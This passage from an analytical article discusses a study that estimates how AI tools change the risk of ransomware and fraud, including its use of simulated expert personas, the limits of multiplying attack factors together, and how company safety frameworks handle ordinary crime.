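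Nine human experts, out of 43 the team approached, made these estimates for ransomware against small companies. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each number, discussed their disagreements in an online workshop, then estimated again. This took so much work that the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other scenarios, giving it five invented expert personalities. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The finding that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore depends on simulated experts.

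The two decreases may be weak evidence about crime. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might hinder attackers who were already skilled, which is reasonable. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, and this can lower an average by itself. Suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but has a 5 per cent chance of doing $50 million. The average is about $3.5 million. An estimator who expects the usual damage to rise to $1.2 million, but forgets the rare disaster, will report a fall of almost two thirds.

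The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the amount of damage, than about the chance of success. Unlike a probability, the number of criminals has no obvious upper limit. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70 per cent too low gives a total that is about one-eleventh of what it should be. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

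The main reason for the increase varied across the nine scenarios: sometimes AI mainly increased the number of offenders, and sometimes it mainly increased their success or the damage they did. In the ransomware scenarios, more offenders attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. That fits the argument that cheaper attacks make smaller victims worth targeting.

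The number of attempts per actor was never the main source of change. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts raise the risk that the police will notice, and that offenders lack the infrastructure to make them. Policing and bottlenecks therefore influenced the results, but only because an estimator thought of them. Social limits influenced them in the same way, through guesses about how many more people would offend if the crime became easier.

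### Where the multiplication breaks

The total can grow very quickly if every factor can rise independently, but in real crimes they often can't. In the invented example, suppose the extra attempts help police arrest 50 of the 150 actors at the start of the year, and banks then learn enough to push the success rate back to 2 per cent. Suppose also the offenders are fraudsters who can launder only $15 million between them, and banks return the rest.

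| Situation | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 2% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| AI raises every factor by half | 150 | 75 | 3% | $150,000 | $50.6 million |
| Police arrest 50 actors | 100 | 75 | 3% | $150,000 | $33.8 million |
| Banks also improve their checks | 100 | 75 | 2% | $150,000 | $22.5 million |
| Laundering capacity also runs out | 100 | 75 | 2% | $150,000 before refunds | $15 million |

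AI still increases the damage by half, but not fivefold. With the same limit on laundering, the total would be $15 million even if the police arrested nobody and the banks changed nothing. Multiplying the steps together assumes that an improvement at any step raises the total, but when one step is a bottleneck, improving the others adds nothing, as with the group that had more victims than mules.

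The last two categories in the catalogue of attack steps cover taking data out of a network and damaging or disrupting systems. The catalogue has no step for collecting or laundering a ransom, which makes it easy to overlook these parts of the crime. The size of a ransom can affect the estimate of damage, but the formula does not require an offender to succeed in cashing out.

That omission matters less for ransomware than it would for fraud, because the models measure victims' losses rather than criminals' income. It hardly matters for sabotage and espionage, which don't depend on criminals getting paid.

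Murray and colleagues acknowledge several of the gaps. They left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. They also assumed that offenders could get round safeguards or use a modified open-weight model, but suggest adding the chance of getting such access as a factor. If only half the offenders could get a capable model, the rest would still commit $10 million worth of crime per hundred actors, and the total would be much less than $51 million.

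Other gaps could make the models underestimate the danger. Asking for averages captures rare disasters poorly, and the method cannot easily handle a crime that nobody commits today, because zero multiplied by any increase is still zero. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their models are more useful for showing where experts disagree, which here is mostly about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

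The results for "current" AI are also out of date. The team put the best model's score on Cybench in October 2025 at about 55 per cent of tasks solved, and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent. According to the simulated experts, such models could not meaningfully help with the sophisticated steps of an attack on large infrastructure. The team's risk estimate was significantly higher for a model that could solve every task in both tests. The models of late 2026 are probably closer to that case, although the older estimates of how criminals, police and victims would react may be no more accurate as a result.

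### Ordinary crime in company safety frameworks

Leading AI companies have their own frameworks for deciding when a model needs more protection. Murray and colleagues describe the usual approach as a set of "if-then" rules, under which a company must take certain measures if a model shows a certain level of dangerous capability in a test. Such a framework does not estimate how much crime will follow, whether ordinary fraud or catastrophic attacks. Ordinary crime affects the decision only where it depends on a capability that the company tests.

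That probably covers hacking better than fraud. A test that finds a model can take over a company network may lead to safeguards that also hinder an ordinary ransomware gang. But suppose 50,000 fraudsters each steal an extra $10,000 a year by using a model to hold friendly conversations. Victims lose another $500 million a year, yet the model has shown no ability that a test for dangerous capabilities would flag. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested on romance-baiting conversations had a similar difficulty.

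Companies also deal with ordinary crime after release by investigating accounts and banning offenders. Concentrating on severe capabilities before release makes sense if banks, police and companies can contain the crimes that happen repeatedly.

Some public testing starts from ordinary crime. AISI analyses anonymised usage data for signs of misuse and plans to test consumer apps built on AI models. Its results could help a company estimate, before releasing a model, how much that model would add to fraud.

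Murray and colleagues would like regulators to eventually set limits on expected harm. The total could then include both the $500 million of fraud and the expected damage from rarer attacks. The estimates are currently too uncertain for this, and a company could choose assumptions that kept its model below the limit. An outside reviewer would need to check how many offenders the company assumed and whether it counted on banks or police to stop them.

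The case for estimating ordinary crime before release is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can tighten its safeguards when fraudsters find a profitable use for it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can publish a safer version but cannot make offenders switch to it.
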